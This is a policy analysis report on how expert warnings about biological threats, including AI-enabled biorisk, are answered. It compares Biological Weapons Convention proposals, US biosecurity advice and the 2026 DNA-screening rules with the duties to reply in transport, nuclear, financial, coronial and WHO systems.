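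Meyer repeatedly asked whether anyone would punish an expert who lied, or the government that had nominated the expert. Germany conceded that there would probably be no tangible consequences, since delegates had deleted earlier wording on the problem. Italy thought the damage to both their reputations would itself be a safeguard. Guthrie, who has sat on advisory committees, agrees that experts take the process seriously because they can lose future work over a false declaration.

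Still, declarations of interest address only the smaller part of the problem. A scientist at a military laboratory could honestly declare his employer and still be unable to sign a report that embarrassed it. The EU's rules forbid panel members to take instructions from anyone. The 2025 draft asks for impartiality and good faith, but if a member misbehaves, the chair may raise the matter with the government that nominated him. Some nominees will probably not feel free to act independently. Excluding government scientists would also have a drawback, because some of the people who best understand biological defence work only for governments.

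### The chemical weapons board

The negotiators have a working example in the Scientific Advisory Board of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which enforces the chemical weapons treaty from The Hague. States nominate candidates for the 25-member board, the OPCW's Director-General appoints them, and they serve in a personal capacity. Poland's delegate told the August session that the board had been really successful, and reported never having seen a state abuse its conflict-of-interest rules to attack a member. India was more pessimistic about experience under the same treaty and mentioned concerns that such questions could become political.

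Under the board's rules, as Panama described them, a member with a conflict of interest can be asked to stay out of the activity concerned or out of all related work. These mild measures answer much of Meyer's question, since the aim is to protect the advice, which doesn't require punishing a country.

The board can study a subject in depth through temporary working groups, and one on AI began work in 2025. The more important difference from the biological proposal is that the board advises a person, the Director-General. His practice is to reply to each report in writing, saying what he accepts and what he intends to do, and member states see both the report and the reply. He has inspectors, laboratories and a budget, so he can carry out some recommendations himself. A written reply is at about the middle of the ladder of obligation, though it rests more on custom than on law.

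The Biological Weapons Convention has no equivalent official. Its experts would address all the members at once, so no single member would be responsible for responding. The head of the Implementation Support Unit could acknowledge a report but has no authority to act on it. The members could partly address this without creating a new organisation, for example by requiring the president of the annual meeting to publish a reply to each recommendation within 90 days. The 2025 draft does not include such a requirement.

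The Chemical Weapons Convention also lets its members vote. In 2021 they decided, by 85 votes to 10, that police may not use aerosols of chemicals that act on the central nervous system. The Scientific Advisory Board had been studying these chemicals for years. Under a consensus rule, any one of the ten objections would have blocked the decision.

### What states could do after a warning

If a scientific warning did get through, four articles of the Convention would bear on what happened next.

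| Article | What it requires of states | What a scientific warning could add |
|---|---|---|
| IV | Take any necessary measures to prohibit and prevent biological weapons work on their territory or under their control | Evidence that existing national measures are no longer enough |
| V | Consult one another and cooperate in solving problems | A subject for consultation that does not begin with an accusation |
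| VI | Cooperate with any investigation the UN Security Council opens after a complaint | Technical support for a complaint, if the evidence points to a state |
| VII | Assist a member that asks for help, if the Security Council decides that a violation has exposed it to danger | Advice on what kind of help would work |

Article VI is nearly useless for raising an alarm about AI-enabled misuse, because it only lets a state complain that another state has broken the treaty. It does not cover complaints against a company whose chatbot helps malicious users. Where a government is the suspect, any of the Security Council's five permanent members can veto an investigation. In 2022, Russia lodged a complaint about laboratories in Ukraine that had American support. Only China voted with it for an inquiry, while the United States, Britain and France voted against and the other ten members abstained.

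Article V is more flexible because it also covers problems that are not breaches. So far, states have called formal consultative meetings under it only over accusations. Cuba called one in 1997, alleging that an American aircraft had spread a crop pest, and Russia called one in 2022 before taking its accusations to the Security Council. Neither meeting settled the matter. A report from a science committee might allow a less confrontational use of the article, in which several governments with large AI industries compare how they test models for biological risks. The article would require them to consult, but not to reach agreement.

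Article VII applies too late to prevent a violation, and no state has ever invoked it. Past Review Conferences have agreed that members could send emergency help before the Security Council decides, which matters a great deal if an outbreak is spreading, but members are not required to send it.

Article IV already binds every member and doesn't depend on the Security Council. It requires each government to take "any necessary measures" to prevent people under its jurisdiction from acquiring biological weapons. An AI model is not a biological agent or a means of delivery, so the article does not obviously require anyone to restrict one. But which measures are necessary depends on what people can do. If a committee of international experts reported that a certain kind of AI tool had made a biological weapon much easier to obtain, a government that left its laws unchanged could no longer claim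 ignorance, and would have a harder time arguing that it was doing everything necessary.

No one is responsible for deciding whether a government has met this duty, and the Convention has no court. The 2025 draft sets only soft expectations for national laws on emerging technologies. States "should" take account of their own circumstances and relevant international instruments as they develop measures against misuse, and the draft encourages them to scan voluntarily for new dangers to give early warning. A bolder committee could still make Article IV useful by recommending, for example, that every member state require companies to screen orders for synthetic DNA. Such a recommendation would accuse no one and reveal nothing to an attacker, so it would have a reasonable chance of being adopted by consensus. It would also be easy to check which governments had introduced the requirement by the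 following year.

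## Advice without a duty to answer in the United States

On 5 November 2026 the White House told federally funded scientists to buy synthetic DNA only from companies that screen their orders. In December 2006 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) had advised the government to develop standards for such screening. Officials published voluntary guidance in 2010, but nearly 20 years passed between the board's advice and a rule with penalties. No law required anyone to answer the board or set a deadline for doing so.

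The problem was well known throughout. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) begins its history in 2002, when scientists first made a virus from chemicals. It describes American practice since then as a series of reactive steps, with private companies writing screening software years before the government asked for it.

### How long the answers took

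Most of NSABB's advice has concerned research on dangerous pathogens. The table lists three of its reports alongside three presidential instructions on the same subjects. Only the instructions came with deadlines.

| Advice or order | Date | Deadline | What the government issued | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSABB: oversee dual-use research | June 2007 | None | First federal policy, 29 March 2012 | 4 years 9 months |
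| NSABB: review the riskiest gain-of-function projects before funding them | 24 May 2016 | None | White House guidance, 9 January 2017 | 7½ months |
| NSABB: widen the oversight | 27 January 2023 | None | White House policy, 6 May 2024 | 15 months |
| President Biden: write a framework for DNA screening | 30 October 2023 | 180 days | Framework, 29 April 2024 | 6 months; two days late |
| President Trump: replace the 2024 research policy | 5 May 2025 | 120 days | New policy, 20 July 2026 | 14½ months; 10½ months late |
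| President Trump: replace the DNA framework | 5 May 2025 | 90 days | New policy, 5 November 2026 | 18 months; 15 months late |

NSABB's 2016 report got the quickest answer of the three, in January 2017, mainly because of pressures outside the board. In October 2014 the government had stopped funding certain experiments on influenza and two coronaviruses until it had a policy for them, so scientists with suspended projects had a strong reason to press for one. The Obama administration also wanted to finish the policy before leaving office, and did so with 11 days left. The health department then took another 11 months to write its own procedure and lift the funding pause.

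The policy that resulted from the board's 2023 advice gave universities a year to prepare and was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, more than two years after the board's vote. On 5 May, President Trump ordered officials to replace it.

Judging by these six cases, a deadline does not make the government faster, though the cases are too few to prove much and the Biden and Trump administrations had different priorities. A deadline does make a delay visible. In July 2026 the Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, named the dates by which both replacements had been due and reported that it could not determine what had happened to them. It could not have reported a missed date for the 2006 advice on DNA, which had no deadline. But an executive order creates no right that an outsider can enforce in court, so the officials who missed the dates faced no penalty.

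### Which advice the government followed

A board can get a prompt answer and still lose the argument. NSABB's main recommendations from 2016 and 2023 have fared quite differently.

| Recommendation | First response | Position after July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Review the riskiest projects before funding them (2016) | Adopted in 2017 | Kept, with one review body for all agencies |
| Have an outside advisory body evaluate the policy openly (2016) | Adopted loosely; officials asked NSABB for a review when they wanted one | Dropped; the White House science office reviews its own policy |
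| Find ways to oversee risky research whoever pays for it (2016) | Dropped | Still dropped; officials say they need legislation |
| Cover pathogens that cause moderate as well as severe disease (2023) | Adopted in 2024 | Widened to any harmful biological agent |
| Apply dual-use rules to all pathogens, not to a short list (2023) | Changed in 2024 to a longer list | Adopted; the policy judges the risk instead of using a list |
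| Combine the separate policies on dual-use research and pandemic pathogens (2023) | Adopted in 2024 | Kept |

A policy may resemble a recommendation without having resulted from it. A 2022 law also required the White House science office to keep such a policy under review, and many politicians wanted stricter rules after the COVID-19 pandemic. The administration that cancelled the 2024 policy even went further towards NSABB's position on lists than that policy had, probably for its own reasons.

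Officials accepted advice that they could carry out by attaching conditions to grants, but not advice that required power over people who take no federal money. Ten years later, they still lack that power. In *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025), the Congressional Research Service explains that federal policy generally does not reach privately funded research. The main exception is a programme that controls a list of especially dangerous agents and toxins.

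### Who has to identify dangerous research

Under the July 2026 policy, a scientist applying for funding makes the first judgement about whether her project could make a biological agent more dangerous, and she must state it in writing. An official at her university certifies the statement under penalty of law. If the project might meet that description, a university committee of at least five people with relevant expertise analyses its risks and benefits with her.

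The funding agency then checks every statement and looks for risky projects that the scientist and university missed. It must send any projects that might qualify to the new independent review body, which should make a recommendation within 90 days. The body may also audit up to a quarter of the statements in which scientists reported no concern. A scientist or institution can lose federal life-sciences funding for up to five years over a false statement.

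Unlike NSABB, the review body can block funding by doing nothing, because an agency may fund a project of this kind only after the body has reviewed it. The body still only recommends, and the U.S. Government policy does not require an agency that disagrees to give reasons. But the agency must wait for the advice before it can act, which puts the body in a stronger position than one that can only write to a minister and hope for a reply.

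The policy doesn't mention NSABB. It lists the fields that members of the new body should cover, from microbiology and ethics to law enforcement and cybersecurity. AI is not on the list, though the body may add other fields. NSABB had been working on an assignment about AI models that arose from the 2024 policy, which the July policy replaced. Following AI in biology is now the job of a group of officials that the White House science office will convene.

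Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) describes this group as an oversight body that will review how scientists use and develop the technology, but the policy says only that the group will "monitor advancements". It requires no report, names no one to whom the group must report, and sets no date for the first meeting, although most of the policy's other tasks have deadlines.

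Suppose a university team uses a genome model to design an altered virus. The policy generally permits the work as long as it stays on a computer. If the team applies for a federal grant to build the virus, the project goes through the ordinary review. A company that builds it with its own money needs no review, although a university that takes federal funds must report such privately funded work to its main funding agency once a year. The policy does not cover publishing the model. The 2024 policy had at least recommended that universities watch for computational models that could directly help someone design a dangerous agent.

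There are sensible reasons to limit oversight to laboratory work, because a design on a computer cannot infect anyone, most such designs would not work, and a rule for every biological model would burden thousands of harmless projects. But this oversight depends on federal grants, so it would not cover an attacker who builds a design without applying for one.

Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) reports concern among infectious disease specialists that the policy could weaken preparation for future outbreaks. The U.S. Government denies that it will impede basic research or the development of medical products.

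The policy gave agencies until 18 October to create the review body and until 17 November to issue guidance, and universities have until 16 January 2027 to set up their committees. Officials have a stronger incentive to meet these deadlines than they had in 2025, because the potentially dangerous research that the president suspended cannot resume until the guidance and the review body are in place. As in 2014, scientists who want to restart their projects will complain if the government is late.

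### The DNA rules of November 2026

The DNA synthesis policy shows what happens when a government delay does not suspend existing requirements. The *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024), from the White House science office (OSTP), asked providers to adopt verifiable screening and made federal funding conditional on buying from companies that followed it. After the 2025 order, it was unclear whether the framework still applied. In September 2026, ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* reported that the Trump administration had abandoned it. ASPR's official page, *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, said that agencies would revise or replace it. In *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (Ram 2026), a lawyer warned companies that a stricter standard would begin on 13 October without the promised guidance. The replacement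 appeared 23 days after that date.

The new policy is considerably stronger than the 2024 framework. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, people with federal life-sciences funding may buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from certified suppliers. To be certified, a supplier must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of DNA) with software that NIST has verified, check who the customer is, report concerning orders, and keep records for at least eight years. Laboratory machines that print DNA must block any job that a verified screener has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. NIST will test both the software and the suppliers, whereas the 2024 framework largely relied on companies' own assurances.

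The rules take effect in phases and apply fully from October 2027. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese news report based on coverage in *Science*, gives the reactions of three American specialists. Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubted that NIST would have the money to do so much work in so little time. Kevin Esvelt of MIT welcomed the policy but regretted that it covers only federally funded researchers and excludes very short orders. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins noted that it doesn't cover machines already in laboratories, which manufacturers may offer to buy back but don't have to.

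The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) observes that the policy puts duties on DNA companies and their customers, but not necessarily on the developers of AI models or biological tools. It also reports NIST's warning that current screening software might not detect some dangerous sequences designed with AI. The policy therefore applies at the stage when a design is turned into physical DNA, and its effectiveness will depend on how quickly NIST can improve the tests as the design tools improve.

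Foreign supply is another limit. ChinaTalk estimates that China has about 34% of the world's providers, and a buyer without federal funding could order from one that does not screen. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, is more hopeful that foreign companies will adopt American standards to keep American customers. That seems likely for large companies but less likely for small ones that sell mainly in their home markets.

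### Duties that presidents imposed

Presidents can order an agency to produce an assessment by a given date, which advisers cannot do. President Biden's October 2023 order on AI set four tasks that bear directly on biological misuse.

| Task | What came of it | What remained after the order's revocation in January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| The Department of Homeland Security must assess whether AI could help people make biological and other unconventional weapons | Report completed in April 2024 and published that June | The report, but no duty to update it |
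| The Defense Department must commission a National Academies study of AI and biosecurity | *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* | The study, which appeared two months after the revocation |
| The White House science office must write a DNA-screening framework | Framework issued in April 2024 | An uncertain version, until November 2026 |
| The Commerce Department must require reports from developers of the largest AI models | Reporting began in early 2024 | Nothing |

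The department assessment and the Academies study survived because each was a one-time task, whereas the reporting duty had to be kept in force and ended with the order. This was a significant loss for biology. Developers of general models had to report above 10²⁶ computing operations, but the order set a threshold of 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. That was low enough to cover Evo 2, which falls below the thresholds in California and the EU.

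A single assessment also goes out of date. The Department of Homeland Security wrote its report before AI agents could operate laboratory software competently, and it has no duty to repeat the assessment.

President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 kept much of the substance. It warned that AI could open new ways for malicious people to synthesise pathogens, and gave agencies three main tasks, none with a deadline: make federally funded institutions use DNA providers that screen orders, help those providers share information about suspicious customers, and build tests of the security risks of AI models. The November policy completed the first task a little over 15 months later. It partly achieved the second by requiring screeners to report flagged orders to authorities such as the FBI, though these reports do not by themselves warn other companies. CAISI's agreements with developers and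 its more than 40 evaluations fall under the third.

A plan without dates and an order with a 90-day deadline produced the same policy on the same day. The delay was probably due more to a shortage of staff than to a lack of instructions. The White House office that Congress created in 2022 to prepare for pandemics had lost nearly all its staff by the spring of 2025. Gerald Parker, who led biosecurity work at the National Security Council, resigned that July, before either replacement policy had been written. Few senior officials were then left whose main job was to prevent the delay, though his departure doesn't prove what caused it.

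The shortage may just have moved. The November policy relies on NIST to write standards, verify software and test suppliers, but makes those duties "subject to the availability of funding". In August 2026, *Deterrence by Resilience*, a report from Harvard's Belfer Center (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), recommended building a dedicated biosecurity team at the health department to coordinate work across the government. Elizabeth Sherwood-Randall, who led the project, was President Biden's homeland security adviser, so she knew what such a team could do and may have favored the arrangements from her time in office.

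### Bills before Congress

A statute could outlast a president and give a deadline some force. Members of Congress had introduced several relevant bills by late 2026, but most would create a duty to study or set standards, and none would require an official to reply to an expert warning.

| Bill | What it would require | Closest rung of the ladder |
|---|---|---|
| S. 3741, Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act | Commerce must make DNA providers screen orders and customers; the White House must review biosecurity powers, write a plan to fix the gaps and begin carrying it out | Take measures, but only those in the government's own plan |
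| H.R. 10197 | Screening rules for DNA providers | Take measures on DNA |
| S. 4363 | The next biodefence threat assessment must cover engineered biology and how to modernise the rules | Investigate |
| S. 3952 | NIST must develop standards and evaluation tools for AI, with attention to chemical, biological and similar threats | None; it sets standards |
| H.R. 3029 | NIST must develop guidance on managing risks in engineered biology, including those from AI | None; it sets standards |
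| S. 2938, Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | The Energy Department must run a testing programme that developers of advanced models have to join | Investigate |
| The high-risk research bills of March 2025 | An independent board must approve federal funding for high-risk research | Obey the board's decision |

The entry for H.R. 3029 follows a summary by Congress Docket. Another bill, S. 4069, would help prepare biological data for use in AI models. This might increase the need for oversight, which the bill does not provide. None of the bills had become law by mid-November. Any that are not enacted before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. An earlier proposal for regular assessments of AI and biosecurity lapsed in this way in January 2025.

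S. 3741 comes closest to a general duty to act. Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* summarises the version that Senator Tom Cotton introduced on 29 January 2026. Section 6 of the bill would require the White House to look for gaps in the government's powers, plan how to close them, and start carrying out the plan within existing law. But the White House would choose which gaps to include, so the plan would omit any danger that officials there didn't recognise. An advisory body that had noticed the danger would have no right to add it.

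The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) supports Section 6 and hopes it will lead to a single biosecurity agency, which the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology unanimously recommended. In the FAS publication *Transforming American Biosecurity* (2026), Sam Weiss Evans argues that existing agencies look for dangers where their tools already work, and that responsibility is spread over dozens of them. He suggests that a unified agency could have introduced DNA screening in 18 months instead of two decades. His diagnosis fits the record well, but the 18-month figure is a guess. Congress and the president would still have had to support the rule, and the reluctant head of a single agency could block advice that one of several agencies might have accepted.

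Sherwood-Randall and colleagues would go further on AI than any of these bills. They want mandatory biosecurity tests before models are released, monitoring for misuse afterwards, and incident reports, with a body such as CAISI setting the standards. They also propose a public-private National Institute for Bioresilience to assess threats continuously, and an appendix describes the gaps that stand in its way. Perhaps their most useful idea for designing alerts is a fund for biological early warning with automatic triggers, which would release emergency money without a new decision each time. The fund is meant for disease monitoring, but a similar trigger for AI could release money for an urgent model test as soon as an advisory body asked for one.

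### Whether informal influence is enough

A defender of the present system could reply that the government acts on good advice even without a duty to answer it. The best example is DNA screening. No law obliged the White House to listen to NSABB, the biotechnology commission or anyone else, but it has now adopted much of what they wanted.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group that supports mandatory screening, lists the commission's report, the AI Action Plan and a White House memo on research priorities among the documents that took up the idea. Five Republicans and five Democrats in Congress signed a letter in favour. Representative Chrissy Houlahan, a member of the biotechnology commission, co-sponsored a House bill on the subject.

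On 3 June 2026, scientists, technologists and former officials published an open letter, which GEN's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) reproduces. Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis signed it. The White House issued its policy, which included a duty to keep records, 155 days later.

It is unclear whether the letter led to the policy. By June the policy was ten months overdue under the president's order, so officials had to produce something anyway. According to ChinaTalk, biosecurity had largely dropped off the administration's agenda until alarming incidents with AI models that summer brought it back. The signatories had also asked legislators to make screening mandatory for everyone, but the rule covered only people with federal grants, a limit that NSABB's 2016 advice had also met.

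Also in June, Senator Ossoff asked the White House science office, in a letter published by his office (2026), whether it was considering stricter rules on DNA synthesis and what further powers it needed from Congress. He could embarrass the science office by publishing his questions, but as an individual legislator he could not make it answer them either.

The DNA campaign also had advantages that most warnings lack. Hopkins attributes its momentum to bipartisan agreement on national security, support from industry, and incidents that frightened people. Companies that screened had a commercial reason to want a rule, since they were losing business to competitors that saved money by not screening. A finding that one company's AI model gives too much help with a pathogen would have none of these advantages. The developer would probably oppose it, and competitors might fear similar findings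 about their own models.

The advice also influenced policy slowly, even with all that support. The government could wait a few years for a rule on DNA orders because the advice from 2006 was still correct in 2026, but advice about a particular AI model may be useful for only a few months.

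## How other fields make warnings hard to ignore

When the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, sends the transport secretary a safety recommendation, the secretary has 90 days to answer in writing. NSABB never had a right to such a reply. Nuclear safety, finance, coroners' inquests and international public health have similar rules. These rules rely on deadlines, requirements for what a reply must contain, and letting other people see the exchange. The adviser cannot overrule the recipient, and officials are not fined for staying silent.

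### The transport secretary's 90 days

Since 1975, Congress has required the U.S. secretary of transportation to reply to recommendations from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). Under the current rules, in Title 49 of the U.S. Code, the secretary must say whether he or she will adopt all of a recommendation, part of it or none of it. The reply must give a timetable for whatever will be adopted and detailed reasons for whatever is refused. The NTSB must put every recommendation and reply in a free public database. Only the secretary has to reply, so an airline or carmaker that receives a recommendation can legally ignore it.

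Because the law lists the permitted answers, the secretary can't just acknowledge a recommendation from the board. But the secretary sets the timetable, and the law sets no deadline for finishing. In 2010, Congress added a requirement that the secretary report to it every year on which airline recommendations the department has accepted but not completed, explain any missed date, and list the past year's refusals.

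In 2024 Congress made the database free but repealed the requirement for another annual report, on the status of related regulations. Under the older text, in FindLaw's *Secretary of Transportation's responses to safety recommendations* (2024), the NTSB also had to alert Congress if the secretary failed to submit that report. Airline and pipeline recommendations still have their own annual reports, but road and railway recommendations now get less regular scrutiny.

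The NTSB has long said that recipients adopt roughly four-fifths of its recommendations. The board does the scoring itself, and its investigators may avoid proposing things they expect everyone to refuse. The figure is still decent evidence that a respected public body can persuade people without legal force. It doesn't show how much the 90-day deadline to reply increases adoption, because it combines the transportation secretary's replies with those of companies and states that have no duty to reply.

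The board's campaign for automatic systems that stop trains before they collide suggests that the deadline for answering adds little when a remedy is expensive. The board first called for these systems in 1970, and from 1975 officials had to answer its recommendations. But most railways installed the systems only after Congress ordered them to in 2008, following a crash in Los Angeles that killed 25 people. They finished at the end of 2020.

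### When the energy secretary says no

The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB) advises the energy secretary on safety at the sites where the United States makes and maintains nuclear weapons. It can't order a site to close or change its procedures, but the U.S. Code's *Board recommendations* (2023) requires the secretary to have a long, mostly public exchange with the board.

| Step | Time allowed |
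|---|---|
| The secretary comments on a draft | 30 days, or longer if the board agrees |
| The secretary accepts or rejects the published recommendation, in whole or in part | 45 days, plus up to 45 more |
| After a rejection, the board reaffirms or revises its advice | No limit |
| The secretary makes a final decision and sends the reasons to six congressional committees | 30 days |
| The secretary produces a plan for whatever he or she has accepted | 90 days, plus up to 45 more |
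| The department carries out the plan | One year, or a report to Congress on the delay |

Congress added the draft stage in 2013, and Counsel Stack's *Board recommendations*, a more recent copy of the law, still includes it. This stage helps the board correct mistakes, but it also lets the department argue for softer wording before the public sees anything.

A secretary who wants to refuse must do so twice, the second time in front of Congress. Accepting creates a much stronger duty, because the department must then carry out its plan. If money or the needs of the weapons stockpile make that impracticable, the secretary must report this to the president and Congress. No other system considered here comes as close to the top of the ladder of obligation, but the duty binds only a secretary who has agreed to it. That gives a cautious secretary a reason to accept as little as possible or to answer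 vaguely.

ExchangeMonitor's *DNFSB Demands DOE Formally Accept or Reject Pantex Safety Recommendations* (2019) describes how the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board had to press the Department of Energy for a formal yes or no on safety defects the board believed it had found at a Texas plant where the government assembles and dismantles nuclear weapons. So even when a law lists the permitted answers, someone has to send back any reply that gives none of them.

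The process can also be slow. Leone (2020), in *DNFSB Gives Energy Dept. More Time to Reply to Recommendation*, reports that in April 2020 the department asked for 45 more days to answer advice against changing the federal nuclear safety rules. The board agreed the next day. The department later rejected at least part of the advice and issued its final decision, with reasons, in October 2021 (Department of Energy, 2021), about 18 months after it asked for the extension.

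For an "imminent or severe threat", the law has the board skip the draft and write to the secretary and the president at the same time. The president then decides and must promptly give Congress his reasons, though the law sets no number of days. Classified information stays out of all published documents.

The board can also see far more than most advisers. With limited exceptions, the law entitles it to "prompt and unfettered access" to the sites, their staff and their information. Twice a year it must tell Congress about each written request that the secretary has denied. In July, DNFSB (2026) noted that it had listed no formal denials in its January report but had raised concerns about delayed responses, which can keep documents from the board without a refusal.

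### Act or explain

Financial regulators, like people who worry about biological attacks, have to act before a disaster, on evidence that reasonable people dispute. After the 2008 financial crisis, the EU created the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) to look for dangers to the financial system as a whole. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 1092/2010* (2010), as it has stood since November 2025, provides for warnings and recommendations. A warning describes a significant risk, and nobody has to reply to it. In a recommendation, the ESRB asks a government, a supervisor or another authority for a remedy by a stated date, and the recipient must act or explain why it has not.

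An "act or explain" rule makes following the recommendation the default, which an ordinary duty to respond does not. The recipient must report to the ESRB, the European Parliament, the Commission and the Council, which represents national governments. If the ESRB finds the recipient's explanation inadequate, it tells the Parliament and the Council. If the recommendation was public, the Parliament may then invite the ESRB's chair to present that finding. In practice, the ESRB grades recipients on a scale from full compliance to none, with a separate grade for inaction that is adequately explained.

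Requiring explanations becomes a formality unless someone competent judges them. Many corporate governance codes let companies depart from a rule if they explain why, and companies often give stock phrases that tell shareholders very little. The ESRB has the data and expertise to recognise such replies, but it is hardly a neutral judge of objections to its own advice.

The European Systemic Risk Board's work on housing suggests that warnings alone often achieve too little. In 2016 the board published warnings to eight countries about risks in their housing markets. Three years later it sent six of them formal recommendations, a stronger measure, because it thought they had not done enough. This doesn't prove that recommendations work better, since house prices and household debt have many causes.

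The ESRB can issue a warning more easily than it can publish one. Its governing board has 37 voting members, most of them heads of national central banks. If all attend, 19 votes are enough to adopt a warning, but 25 are needed to adopt a recommendation or to publish either one. The ESRB must also tell the Council before deciding whether to publish, which gives governments time to object. Many of the voters run institutions that could receive the advice, so they know the subject well and may be reluctant to embarrass one another.

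Even a confidential warning goes to the Parliament, the Council and the Commission, under strict secrecy rules, so the body it is addressed to knows that others have read it.

### Coroners' reports to prevent future deaths

Coroners in England and Wales investigate unexplained and unnatural deaths, and since 2013 they have had a duty to warn. According to the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Reports to Prevent Future Deaths* (2026), a coroner must write a report if an investigation raises a concern that other people could die and the coroner believes someone should take action. The guidance calls the first condition "a relatively low threshold". The danger need not have contributed to the death under investigation. The coroner sends the report to a person or organisation that may have the power to act, usually within ten working days of the inquest, or before it if the matter is urgent.

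The recipient has 56 days to reply, though the coroner may extend the deadline. *Action to prevent other deaths*, the part of the coroners' regulations that covers replies, requires the recipient either to describe what it has done or will do, with a timetable, or to explain why it proposes to do nothing.

Coroners describe the danger but must not prescribe a remedy. A coroner may be quite sure that a hospital's handover between shifts is dangerous without knowing how to run a ward. Coroners also can't withdraw a report, even one based on a misunderstanding, so the recipient uses its reply to correct the mistake. It has no legal obligation beyond replying. A mistaken report therefore takes up some of the recipient's time and perhaps embarrasses it, so it is reasonable for the law to let a single coroner send a report on fairly modest evidence.

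Coroners used the power to issue 550 reports in 2023, 132 more than the year before, according to the Chief Coroner's figure cited by the law firm Mills & Reeve. The number depends partly on how individual coroners see their job, since the courts have accepted that two coroners could reasonably reach opposite conclusions from the same facts. The increase therefore doesn't necessarily mean that Britain became more dangerous.

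The Chief Coroner publishes most reports and replies, along with a list of organisations that have missed the deadline. The first list named 36 organisations, 16 of them in health and care, according to Mills & Reeve. Bevan Brittan's *Non responses to prevention of future deaths PFD reports* says the Chief Coroner called the list a "Badge of Dishonour" and promised to publish it annually.

In 2013, the Ministry of Justice's *Summary of Rule 43 reports and responses* already named organisations that were late in replying to coroners, under an earlier system with the same 56-day deadline. More than a decade later, the Chief Coroner's list of late organisations still had 36 names. Coroners send hundreds of reports a year, so this suggests that most recipients do reply. The list doesn't give a response rate, because one report may go to several organisations and a late reply takes a name off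 the list.

A reply also doesn't prove that anything changed. A hospital might promise new training by March, but the rules don't require anyone to check whether it happened. An outside team from universities in Oxford, Birmingham and London does part of this work through the Preventable Deaths Tracker, a website where people can search the reports and look for recurring hazards.

### Emergencies under the International Health Regulations

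The International Health Regulations are the main global rules on outbreaks that could cross borders. WHO's *International Health Regulations* states that they bind 196 countries and that the version with the 2024 amendments has applied to 182 of them since 19 September 2025. The United States is among the countries that rejected the amendments.

The amended text in the World Health Assembly's *Strengthening preparedness for and response to public health emergencies through targeted amendments* (2024) requires a government to notify WHO of any event that may be an international emergency within 24 hours of assessing it. This applies whatever the event's origin, including a laboratory accident or a deliberate release. If WHO hears of an outbreak from another source, such as a newspaper, the government must give at least an initial reply to its questions within 24 hours. If the government rejects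 WHO's help, WHO should still share what it knows with other countries if the danger is serious enough. However, the 24 hours for notification start only when officials have made their assessment, so a ministry that is reluctant to find out can delay notification by assessing the event slowly.

WHO's Director-General decides whether to declare an emergency, after consulting the affected country and a committee of experts. The country has no veto, and if it still disagrees with the Director-General's preliminary view after 48 hours, the procedure continues without its consent. The 2024 amendments created a higher level, the "pandemic emergency", but governments refused to add a lower one, an early alert for events that don't yet amount to an emergency.

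After a declaration, the Director-General issues temporary recommendations, which the regulations define as "non-binding advice". Governments have accepted a legal duty to report dangerous outbreaks to WHO, but they have no legal duty to follow its recommendations.

A government that goes beyond WHO's advice and significantly disrupts travel or trade, for example by turning travellers away, must give WHO its health reasons within 48 hours and review the measure within three months. A government that does less than WHO recommends does not have to explain why. This difference reflects the regulations' second purpose, preventing needless disruption.

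The duty to explain has not restrained governments much. Dozens of countries restricted travel against WHO's advice during the West African Ebola epidemic of 2013–16, and most countries did so in early 2020.

The Ebola epidemic of 2026 was an early test of the amended rules. Business Today's *Why WHO has declared the Ebola outbreak in DR Congo and Uganda* (2026) describes the declaration in May, when the Democratic Republic of the Congo had eight confirmed cases and 246 suspected ones, and Uganda had two. WHO judged that the outbreak was not a pandemic emergency and advised other countries not to close their borders. WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026) reports that by late August Uganda had found no new cases since 16 July, while the epidemic was still growing rapidly in the Congo. One declaration covered both countries, so local conditions, including the fighting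 in eastern Congo, probably explain the difference more than anything WHO wrote.

WHO's temporary recommendations expire after three months unless the Director-General renews them, so the organization has to review advice that might otherwise continue out of habit. allAfrica's *Second Meeting of the Ihr Emergency Committee* (2026) reproduces the August version, which marks each item as new, modified or extended since 22 May. WHO (2026) updated the recommendations again in late November.

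### The five systems on the ladder

The ESRB and WHO each appear twice, because their rules for a warning or notification differ from those for a recommendation.

| System | Who must respond, and when | Permitted answers | Publicity | Record | Rung |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NTSB recommendation | Transport secretary, 90 days | Adopt, adopt in part or refuse, with a timetable or reasons | Free public database | Recipients of all kinds adopt about four-fifths, by the board's count | Reply with reasons by a deadline |
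| DNFSB recommendation | Energy secretary, 45 days plus up to 45 | Accept or reject; a rejection leads to a second round | Public, except classified parts | Written decisions, some of them slow or unclear | Reply with reasons; after acceptance, take measures unless an exception applies |
| ESRB warning | Nobody | Any | Two-thirds vote to publish | Six of eight countries warned in 2016 later received recommendations | No duty |
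| ESRB recommendation | The authority named, by the date stated | Act or explain | Two-thirds vote to publish | The ESRB grades compliance | Just below the top |
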